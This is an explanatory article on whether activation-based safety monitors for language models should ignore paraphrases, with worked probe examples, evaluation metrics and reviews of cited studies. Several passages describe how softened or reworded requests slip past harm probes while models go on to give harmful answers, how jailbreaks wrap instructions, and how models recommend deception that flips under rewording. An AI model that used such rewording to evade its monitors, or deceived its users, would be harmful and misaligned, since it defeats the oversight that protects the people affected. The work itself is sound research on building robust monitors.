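# Should Activation-Based Monitors Be Invariant to Paraphrase, and Are They?

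## What an activation-based monitor reads and what a paraphrase changes

An activation-based monitor judges a language model's input or behaviour from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The monitor turns these numbers into a score or an alarm. A monitor's target is what it should detect, usually a request for help with something dangerous. Researchers also build monitors for deception and for planted instructions meant to hijack a model. Because the monitor reads activations rather than words, it is not guaranteed to give the same verdict when someone rewords a request and keeps its meaning. A monitor that does give the same verdict is invariant to the rewording.

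*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses monitors of this kind in public versions of its Gemini model. The method began as a way to find out what information sits where inside a network, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to Alain and Bengio (2016). Developers like it mainly because it takes little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes about a millionth of the compute of using a second language model as a monitor. In a trial on live traffic at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an activation-based first stage passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that takes more compute. The whole system used roughly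 a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on every exchange.

### From a request to an alarm

A user might ask a model a harmless question such as "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?", where a process is a running program. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word and the question mark is one token, the question has eleven tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. That vector is the activation at that layer and position. Llama-3.3-70B, the model McKenzie and colleagues monitored, has 80 layers, so it would produce 880 activations for this question.

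Within a layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier positions, but not later ones, into each position. The activation at "kill" therefore depends on "How do I kill" but not on the later words about a frozen process, while the activation at the question mark can carry information about the whole sentence.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes one activation h and computes

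s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and the dot means: multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results. To find w and b, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model without altering it, and fit the probe so that the harmful ones score high. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat this kind of probe, on a single layer, as the baseline for the field. Choices of layer differ. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model, McKenzie and colleagues picked the 31st of 80 by cross-validation, and Cunningham and colleagues join up the activations of all layers, which let fewer attacks through than any smaller selection they tried.

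Real activations are too long to print, but three invented numbers will do. Let h = (0.8, −0.4, 1.5), w = (1, 2, −0.5) and b = −0.3. Then s = 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.75 − 0.3 = −1.05. If the developer has set the alarm threshold T at 2, the request passes. A score of 2 or more would have triggered whatever the developer attached to the alarm, such as a refusal or a second look by a slower classifier. (Many monitors score every token and then average the scores or take the highest.)

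### The same activation through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can name. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives the common TopK form. Leaving out a step that first rescales h, it is

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, k)

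ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, the first line, scores every feature in the dictionary against h, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then uses these k scores to build ĥ, an approximation of h, and training makes ĥ closer to h. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 512,000 features, with 64 active on any one token. At "kill" in the example, one active feature might track the ending of computer programs and another might track violence.

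A single feature can serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature's value passes a threshold. In a 2024 Transformer Circuits Thread article, Anthropic's researchers reported finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, backdoors in code, and dangerous content such as bioweapons. They also warned against reading too much into these findings, since a model can have a feature for lying without ever lying.

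More often, developers feed many features into a classifier. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one fitted on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), a topic monitor for Gemma 3 uses 150 selected features from each of ten layers, giving it 1,500 inputs instead of the full dictionaries. It isn't settled whether using features works better than a plain probe. Another 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread compared the two on prompts related to bioweapons, and Tillman and Mossing summarise the gain from features as minor. Their own SAE classifier beat the plain probe when they took each feature's highest value across the text. Two earlier comparisons they cite found little or no benefit without that step.

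### What AUROC leaves out

The most common grade for a monitor makes no use of the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two cases. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The other grade, TPR at 1% FPR, fixes the threshold so that 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, and then counts the share of true cases the monitor catches.

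The two can differ widely. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. One harmless request scores 5, another scores 3, and the other 98 score below 2. All ten harmful requests score 6. With T at 4, the monitor catches every harmful request and raises an alarm on one of the 100 harmless ones. The harmful request scores higher in all 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so AUROC is 1.

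Suppose someone rewords the harmful requests and the scores of five of them drop to 2.5. Each of those five now scores below two harmless requests, which makes ten lost pairs. The AUROC remains high at 0.99, but the monitor now catches only five of the ten harmful requests. Lowering T enough to catch the other five would also flag two harmless requests, double the false-alarm budget.

Ordinary typing errors have a similar effect on a real probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, then added about three typos per message to the test set. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925. TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts.

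AUROC also doesn't change when all scores drift together. Adding 2 to every score in the invented test set leaves the order of every pair the same, but a second harmless request now crosses the threshold of 4. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect after updates to the underlying model, with the prompts held fixed. In their worst case, the false-alarm rate at an unchanged threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058. A developer can correct for this kind of drift by resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, but recovering the five lost requests above requires a better probe.

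Even without rewording, a monitor with a high AUROC can miss most positive cases at a low false-positive rate. A monitor that Gao tested on a tool-using agent reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold locked for a 5% false-positive rate. Gao had wanted at least 40 positive cases and labels the result as insufficiently supported. The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but on the test datasets it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. A study of rewording that reports only AUROC therefore leaves it mostly unclear how many positive cases a monitor would catch at a low false-positive rate.

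### Kinds of rewording

"Paraphrase" covers many kinds of edits. The versions of the example request below show the kinds that matter for monitors, ordered roughly by how much of the text they change.

| Kind of rewrite | The request afterwards |
|---|---|
| Typos and punctuation | How do I kill a frozen procwss on my laptop. |
| Synonyms | How do I stop a frozen process on my laptop? |
| Sentence structure | A frozen process on my laptop: how do I kill it? |
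| Register | Kindly advise how one may terminate an unresponsive process on a laptop computer. |
| Translation | Comment arrêter un processus bloqué sur mon ordinateur portable ? |
| Added context or framing | I teach a computing class for beginners and a student asked me this: how do I kill a frozen process on my laptop? |

David and colleagues studied typing errors including neighbouring-key slips, full stops in place of question marks, stray capitals and missing spaces. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested more of the edits in the table. They added typos at increasing intensity, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated sentences. Unlike the other edits, negation turns a true statement into a false one, so a probe for truth ought to change its output.

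Linguistic typologies divide the middle of the range more finely. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes, among other types, replacing a word with a near-synonym, changing the order, and changing the spelling. Word-level edits are the most common in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which has 4,733 additions or deletions and 4,138 substitutions by a contextual near-synonym, compared with 731 syntax-based changes. A monitor that holds up on that mix of paraphrases has had little testing on changes in sentence structure.

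The changes at the bottom of the table can leave the original wording intact. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of altering a conversation, all of which change the model's computation. One lightly paraphrased it, another kept every word but packed the whole conversation into a single user message, and the third only put a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) in front. Separate monitors were trained on each version to predict what the model had done in the original conversation. Monitors with the original activations did best, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative, so much of the useful signal was also available from altered copies.

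### One changed word

The mildest synonym swap changes "kill" to "stop". The first three tokens, "How do I", keep exactly the same activations, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The words after the swap are also unchanged, but attention carries information from the fourth token to every later position, so the activations at "frozen", at "laptop" and at the question mark all change. A typo can change more, since a misspelt word may split into several tokens and shift the position of every token after it.

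*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, a prompt and its paraphrase almost surely produce different activations at the final token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly drawn starting weights fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. The argument also applies at any position after the changed word, treating the prompt as if it ended there. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts produced the same activation.

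The theorem puts no lower limit on how far apart the two activations are, and coarse rounding could in principle make them equal. Still, exact invariance of the activations is unattainable, and it fails slightly even for identical text. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied only the batch size (how many requests the hardware handles at once) and found that activations in one common 16-bit format moved by about 1%, purely from rounding. Across all the changes of batch size and number format, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts flipped.

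So the thing to ask about is the score and the decision. For a linear probe the link is exact. If rewording turns h into h′, then

s′ − s = w·(h′ − h)

and any movement at right angles to w, however large, leaves the score where it was. Suppose "stop" turns the invented activation into (0.6, −0.5, 1.4). The score falls by 0.35, from −1.05 to −1.40, and the request passes as before. Take the same 0.35 off a harmful request that scored 2.1, and it lands at 1.75, under the threshold, with no alarm.

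## Which rewrites a monitor should ignore

The request whose score fell from 2.1 to 1.75 was as harmful as before, so the monitor was wrong to let it pass. But some rewrites should change the verdict. For example, a truth probe's verdict should change when a rewrite negates a true statement. Which rewrites a monitor should ignore therefore depends on what it is meant to detect.

Write x for a text, x′ for a rewrite of it, and target(x) for the correct answer on x, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The condition is then

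if target(x) = target(x′), then alarm(x) = alarm(x′)

if target(x) ≠ target(x′), then alarm(x) ≠ alarm(x′)

For a yes-or-no target, a monitor that breaks either rule is wrong about one of the two texts. But a monitor could follow both rules and still be wrong about every text, if it raised an alarm on each harmless text and on no harmful one. Testing pairs in this way therefore adds to an ordinary accuracy test but can't replace it.

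### Three possible targets

A monitor might be designed to detect the information or action requested, the writer's intent, or a fact about the model, such as what it represents as true or whether it is about to refuse, comply or deceive. The same request can have different intents behind it. For example, someone who asks how to open a lock may have lost a key or may be planning a burglary. A rewrite can change one of these targets without changing the others.

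| Rewrite | What the text asks for | What the writer wants | What the model is about to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" replaces "kill" in the question about a frozen process | Same | Same | Almost always the same |
| The user hints at a harmful aim instead of stating it, and the model now answers | Same | Same | Changed |
| "Fake this data for me" becomes "Is it acceptable to fake data?" | Changed | Perhaps changed | Probably changed |
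| "When is the house next door empty?" follows a remark about a grudge instead of a parcel | Same | Probably changed | Perhaps changed |

Belief is the hardest of these to establish in a language model. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses a practical test for one kind of lie. The researchers ask the model a factual question in a neutral setting and take the reply as its belief. They then put the model under pressure and check whether it contradicts that reply. This test doesn't require them to decide whether the model intends to deceive. The label depends on two of the model's outputs, so the prompt alone doesn't determine it.

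### The same request, refused and then answered

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. Language models wrote the versions that the benchmarks lacked and checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The model gave at least one answer to 12 of the blunt requests and to 340 of the indirect ones.

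Karne graded each answer against the original request and found that softer wording usually did not make a request safe to answer. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt and answered in a softer version, 297 drew at least one answer that both graders rated harmful.

A monitor of what the text asks for should therefore give the same verdict on all three versions, while a monitor that predicts refusal should change its verdict on those 344. A developer who uses a refusal predictor as a harm detector will get no warning about the requests that the model goes on to answer.

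Karne's activation probes were built to detect harm, but their results still depended on wording. At a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, a linear probe flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 43% of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 67% of those the model refused but only 21% of those the model answered. A probe that learned which tokens to weight did about the same, at 71% and 22%.

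Models can also refuse a harmless request in one wording and accept it in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested nine models on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for a severe conflict with similar prompts it had accepted, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. This measure of conflict is indirect because it combines differences in word vectors and in the model's predictions. The paraphrases also needed a sentence similarity of only 0.60, so some may have changed the meaning.

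That last problem is common, because a rewrite can look like a paraphrase but ask for something else. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), requests for local businesses were never refused when phrased as a list. When phrased in terms of advice or trust, requests about doctors or nursing homes were refused 64–84% of the time. Advising someone on which doctor to trust requires judging quality, while listing nearby doctors doesn't, so a monitor that tracks what the text asks for could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

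*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports how hard it is to change only one characteristic of a prompt. The researchers had a language model edit one characteristic, such as the stated goal, in each of 200 prompts. The model refused 40 of the edits, and only 116 of the 160 it made passed a check that the intended characteristic had changed and the other important ones had not. The edit with the largest effect on refusal turned a request to do something into a question about whether doing it is acceptable. That edit changes what a full answer would contain, so a monitor's verdict may properly change too.

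### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A probe can track harmfulness and ignore refusal only if the model's activations represent the two separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they do. The experiments rely on the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the user's text. These create two natural places to read an activation: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model replies.

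Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse it. The model's mistakes show this. When it accepted a harmful instruction, the activations were closer to those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for accepted instructions, most of which were harmless, at the end of the prompt. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

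The researchers tested whether these groupings affected the output by subtracting one group's average activations from another's and adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model ran. In one example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the prompt describes a user who wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

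"No" is ambiguous here because it is both the correct reply about cakes and a word of refusal. A reader raised this in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers agreed that their refusal direction may produce refusal words without representing a decision to decline. The finding about harmfulness doesn't depend on whether it represents one.

When the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles, a rewrite that moves the activation only along the refusal direction barely affects a linear probe aligned with harmfulness. But *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely coupled at middle depth and separate most in the late layers, so a harm probe on a middle layer would tend to pick up refusal too. What drives refusal also differs between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a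 Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal, while in Llama it draws on broader moral content. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS, the written reasoning could change refusal to compliance or the reverse, so the prompt alone isn't enough to predict whether the model will refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier. They concluded that a model's harmfulness signal is more robust to varied instructions than its refusals. In Karne's tests, however, a reimplementation of Latent Guard flagged 87% of the blunt requests but only 44% of the softened, indirect ones. On the 344 requests that the model stopped refusing, the harmfulness signal fell by an average of 3.8 times its standard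 deviation on ordinary prompts.

The two results can both be right. Many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) add text around a harmful instruction but leave the instruction intact, while softening removes the plain statement of the aim. The signal therefore seems to depend on how openly a harmful aim is stated, which usually corresponds to the request being made but can differ from it.

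Karne found more direct evidence of this in Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that is itself a language model. Karne computed the average change in its activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added that change while the classifier read indirect requests. The share of requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. When the change was computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, and so represented bluntness alone, the share still rose to 96%.

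### A deceptive answer that turns honest

A paraphrase that preserves a question's meaning can still change the correct verdict for a deception monitor, because the model may respond differently to the new wording. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the model must recommend either correcting the manager or accepting the praise. Honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise. The researchers then reworded each scenario and counted how often the recommendation flipped.

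Honest recommendations very rarely flipped, but a substantial portion of the deceptive ones became honest. This pattern held on both sets of dilemmas, regardless of how long the models reasoned before answering. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the model's internal space, so a small change is enough to move the model out of them.

The rewording probably explains only part of the effect. The paraphrases also varied the order of the options, and the models favoured the option listed last. Sampling a new answer to the same prompt also flipped deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Moreover, recommending that a user deceive a manager is quite different from deceiving the user. Even with these caveats, a label of "deceptive" applies only to one run of the model on one text.

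Suppose a tester collects 100 prompts that led a model to deceive, rewords them all and reuses the original labels. If the model answers 30 of the reworded prompts honestly, a perfect deception monitor will raise 70 alarms and the tester will record 30 misses. The monitor was correct in those 30 cases, and the tester should have labelled the new answers.

A tester can't always do this from the model's reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict the final recommendation from the preceding reasoning, it was about 97% accurate for honest recommendations and about 53% accurate, no better than chance, for deceptive ones. That gap is one reason to want a monitor that uses activations.

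### The argument for invariance

The case for ignoring a paraphrase rests on four premises.

1. The monitor's job is to separate texts where the target is present from texts where it is absent.
2. A paraphrase leaves the target as it was.
3. The cost of a wrong verdict depends on the target and not on the wording.
4. Wording gives no information about the target beyond what the content already gives.

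If all four conditions hold, the evidence and the consequences of an error are the same for both texts, so there is no reason for the monitor to treat them differently. The conditions nearly hold when the target is what the text asks for, because the text's content determines the answer. The dilemmas show that a paraphrase can change the target when the target is the model's own behaviour.

Contrary to the premise about costs, the harm from missing a request does depend on its wording, because wording affects whether the model refuses. Missing a blunt request does little harm if the model would have refused it anyway, while missing a soft one can mean that someone gets a harmful answer. This is a reason for monitors to be more sensitive to soft requests, but Karne's probes were less sensitive to them.

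Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. If the target is what the writer wants, wording can carry real information.

### What is said and what is meant

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence literally means from what a speaker means by it. In one of his examples, a driver who has run out of petrol hears from a passer-by that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by states only where the garage is, but the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the remark would be no help. Listeners make such inferences by assuming that the speaker is trying to be useful and by considering the situation and the speaker's choice of words.

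The same literal request can therefore come with different aims. "Which of these medicines should I never take together?" and "Which of these medicines make a deadly combination?" call for the same list. The first sounds like it comes from a careful patient, while the second might come from the same patient, a novelist, or someone dangerous. A monitor for what the text asks for should score both questions the same, but a monitor for what the writer wants could reasonably score the second as more suspicious.

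Context can change the intent behind a sentence even when its wording stays the same. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) built pairs of messages that end in identical words about a finished birdhouse. Before those words, the sender says they are proud of it in one message and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon could distinguish the two intentions using the model's activations at a point where the text was the same. An intent monitor given only the last sentence could not tell them apart.

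### Wording as evidence

How much should a suspicious phrase count? Suppose the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 1,000, and that a certain phrase appears in 20% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

(1 / 1,000) × (0.20 / 0.01) = 20 / 1,000 = 1 / 50

In a batch of 1,000 harmful and 1,000,000 harmless requests, the phrase appears in 200 of the harmful ones and 10,000 of the harmless ones. An alarm based on the phrase alone would be false 50 times out of 51. It would be worth raising only if a miss does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when the alarm just sends the request to a second classifier, but it's much less likely when the alarm blocks the user.

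The phrase matters more when the content is already suspicious. Suppose a request's content is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and the phrase is equally strong evidence whatever the content. The content alone brings the odds that the request is harmful to 1 to 10, and the phrase raises them to 2 to 1. If the phrase is missing, the odds are about 1 to 12, since 80% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones lack it. A monitor that raises an alarm at better than even odds will therefore flag this request only if it contains the phrase.

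That breaks the condition whenever the same harmful person could have written either version. Yet if misses and false alarms are equally bad, no rule using this evidence makes fewer mistakes on average. The condition compares the monitor with someone who knows the writer's intent, while the monitor can only estimate it from the evidence. Requiring strict invariance here discards information, which leads to more missed requests or false alarms.

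### Cues that cost nothing to change

The ratio of 20 to 1 lasts only while people choose their words without thinking about the monitor. If harmful users learn to avoid the phrase until only 1% of them use it, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 and the phrase is no longer evidence of harm. The same batch would then contain 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests with the phrase, so the odds would return to 1 to 1,000.

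A monitor that keeps using the old ratio does worse than one that ignores the phrase. It still raises suspicion of harmless users who write the phrase, since they have no reason to stop, and it slightly lowers suspicion of harmful users who dropped it on purpose.

This reply works against cues that users can change without losing any of the help they want, and bluntness seems to be one of them. When Karne softened the requests, the model still supplied the harmful answer in most of the cases where it stopped refusing. Changing a request for faked data into a question about whether faking data is acceptable is different, because the answer doesn't provide the data. Such a cue can stay useful even when everyone knows about the monitor, because avoiding it means giving up some of the help.

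People who have never heard of the monitor won't adapt to it, so even a cue they could easily change is still somewhat useful for judging their requests. But a developer who expects users to try again after a refusal should plan for rewording. That developer's monitor should ignore changes to a request that leave the user with the same help, and its verdict should respond to changes in the help itself.

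### The score and the decision

The condition applies to alarms, and a score can change a lot without affecting whether the monitor raises one. The verdict stays the same as long as the score changes by less than its distance from the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a request that scores 6 in one wording and 4.5 in another raises an alarm both times, whereas the much smaller drop from 2.1 to 1.75 was enough to lose the alarm.

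Karne's version of Latent Guard had an alarm threshold of 2.1 standard deviations. A request that lost 3.8, the average loss among the 344, would have had to start above 5.9 to stay over the threshold. The blunt requests that the model refused started at 4.9 on average. Most of them seemed safely above the threshold, but their average margin was smaller than the average loss.

Some uses need the score itself to be invariant, which is stricter than needing it to stay on the same side of the threshold. If human reviewers read the 100 highest-scoring requests each day, a drop from 6 to 4.5 can take a request off their list even though it is still well above the threshold. A developer who plans to raise the threshold later also needs invariant scores, because a request whose score has dropped could fall below the new threshold.

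For a single alarm, though, a developer can let wording affect the score without letting it determine whether a request is flagged. In the invented example, the odds that the request was harmful were 2 to 1 in one wording and 1 to 12 in the softer one. Lowering the alarm threshold to 1 to 20 flags both, but produces about twelve false alarms for every harmful request caught in the softer wording.

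## How to measure invariance and sensitivity together

A test of a monitor needs rewrites that keep the target and rewrites that reverse it. It has five steps.

1. Choose source texts that the monitor did not train on, some with the target present and some without it.
2. Write several paraphrases of each text and at least one small edit that reverses the target. "How do I get into my email account without the password?" becomes harmful when "my" becomes "my sister's".
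3. Check that the paraphrases kept the target and that the edits reversed it. Relabel or discard any that fail.
4. Set the alarm threshold on separate harmless texts, then run the monitor on every source text and every rewrite.
5. Compare each rewrite with its own source.

Training data should exclude near-copies of the source texts as well as the source texts themselves. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) groups each text with its rewrites and near-duplicates, and never splits a group between training and testing. Its test set has 2,248 rewrites that keep the original label but look like the opposite class. Some are harmful requests in slang or with a persuasive justification, and others are harmless instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent.

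Setting the threshold requires many harmless texts similar to those the monitor will process in use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. With only 100 harmless texts, a single text's score would determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

### Four measurements

Write s(x) for the score of a source text, s(x′) for the score of its rewrite, and σ for the standard deviation of the source texts' scores. The score shift is

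d = (s(x′) − s(x)) / σ

Dividing by σ makes monitors with different scales comparable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses the same unit to measure how far fine-tuning a model moves a probe's average score. For rewording, an average can mislead because increases and decreases cancel. If half the rewrites raise the score by one σ and half lower it by one σ, the mean of d is 0, but the mean absolute value of d is 1.

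The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes at a fixed threshold. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful requests. When the requests are reworded, it misses 8 of those 90 and catches 5 of the 10 it had missed. The flip rate is 13%, but the share it catches falls only from 90% to 87%, because the 5 new catches offset 5 of the 8 new misses.

The change in TPR at 1% FPR is that second kind of number. The tester can compute it with the threshold set on the original harmless texts, which shows how a monitor already in use would perform. The tester can also reset the threshold on reworded harmless texts, which removes any drift that all scores share. In David and colleagues' test, typos pushed malicious prompts below the threshold more readily than they pushed harmless ones above it, so resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance. Detectors with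 similar AUROCs can have very different TPRs. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two linear detectors on the same small model had AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.988, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 65.4% and 83.4% of harmful prompts.

The worst result over n rewrites matters most when users can try again after a refusal. A harmful request passes this test only if the monitor flags all n versions:

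min(s(x′₁), …, s(x′ₙ)) ≥ T

For a harmless request, the highest score across its rewrites has to stay below the threshold T. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful rewrites and each harmful request has five rewrites (n = 5). If the misses all fall on the same requests, 10% of requests have at least one rewrite that the monitor misses. That share rises to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% if the misses are independent, and to 50% if no request has more than one. A worst-case result therefore means little without n, and such results aren't comparable between studies that use different n.

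Comparing the monitor with the model's own refusals also helps. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. At that rate, the models refused 32% of the harmful rewrites, while Latent Guard, reading the end of the instruction, caught 23%.

### Why invariance alone is an empty score

A monitor that labels every input "harmless" has a flip rate of zero on any set of paraphrases, so it is perfectly invariant but useless. The edits that reverse the target reveal this problem, because the monitor's label should change on every one of them and never does.

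In an invented example, monitor A changes its verdict on 4% of paraphrases and 30% of target-reversing edits, while monitor B changes its verdict on 12% of paraphrases and 85% of target-reversing edits. An error is a changed verdict on a paraphrase or an unchanged verdict on a target-reversing edit, so A's error rates are 4% on paraphrases and 70% on reversing edits, and B's are 12% and 15%.

| Monitor | Verdict changes on paraphrases | Verdict changes on reversing edits | Average error |
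|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | 37% |
| B | 12% | 85% | 13.5% |
| Always "harmless" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

B is the better monitor, although a study that tested only paraphrases would have picked A. The average treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which may be wrong for a given use. But B makes 8 points more errors on paraphrases and 55 points fewer on reversing edits, so A comes out ahead only if an error on a paraphrase counts about seven times as much. (To catch an inverted monitor, which would score a perfect 0% here, the tester can count a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right.)

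Real monitors can perform almost as poorly as a coin toss. Mishra and colleagues wrapped one style of jailbreak around both harmful and harmless requests. They then added the share of harmful requests that Latent Guard passed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. The sum was between 0.78 and 0.96 on all 15 models, where a coin toss would give 1.

The score can also respond to a reversal without the verdict changing. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. In the main set of 70 pairs, a probe on a version of Llama 3.1 8B scored the harmful request higher in 58. But at its fixed threshold, it flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the legitimate ones, so its verdict differed within only one pair.

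### Polarity-Aware CCS

Negation can reverse a statement with a single word, which makes statements convenient for testing sensitivity. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built such a test on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels. CCS appends "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another. The probe gives each copy a number p between 0 and 1, and training makes this quantity small:

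(p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The first term is small when the two answers are consistent, meaning p(No) is close to 1 − p(Yes). On its own, it has the same flaw as a test of invariance, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything scores zero on it. The second term adds a penalty of 0.25 for that probe.

Polarity-Aware CCS applies the trained probe to a safe statement and its harmful opposite. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ those for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so a⁺ should be close to h⁻, and a⁻ close to h⁺. Two numbers measure this:

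Polar Consistency = ½[(a⁺ − h⁻)² + (a⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − a⁻)

Contradiction Index = a⁺h⁺ + a⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency is near zero when the outputs match as they should, and negative when the probe scores the safe statement higher with one suffix and the harmful one higher with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In one of Sadiekh and colleagues' simulated examples, outputs of a⁺ = 0.92, a⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89 give a Polar Consistency of about 0.001 and a Contradiction Index of 0.17. A contradictory probe, with outputs of 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46, has a Polar Consistency of −0.21 and a Contradiction Index of 0.74.

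Neither Polar Consistency nor the Contradiction Index is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect Polar Consistency of 0, and only its Contradiction Index of 0.5 reveals the problem. A probe that consistently accepts the harmful statements scores well on both, so the tester also needs to measure ordinary accuracy.

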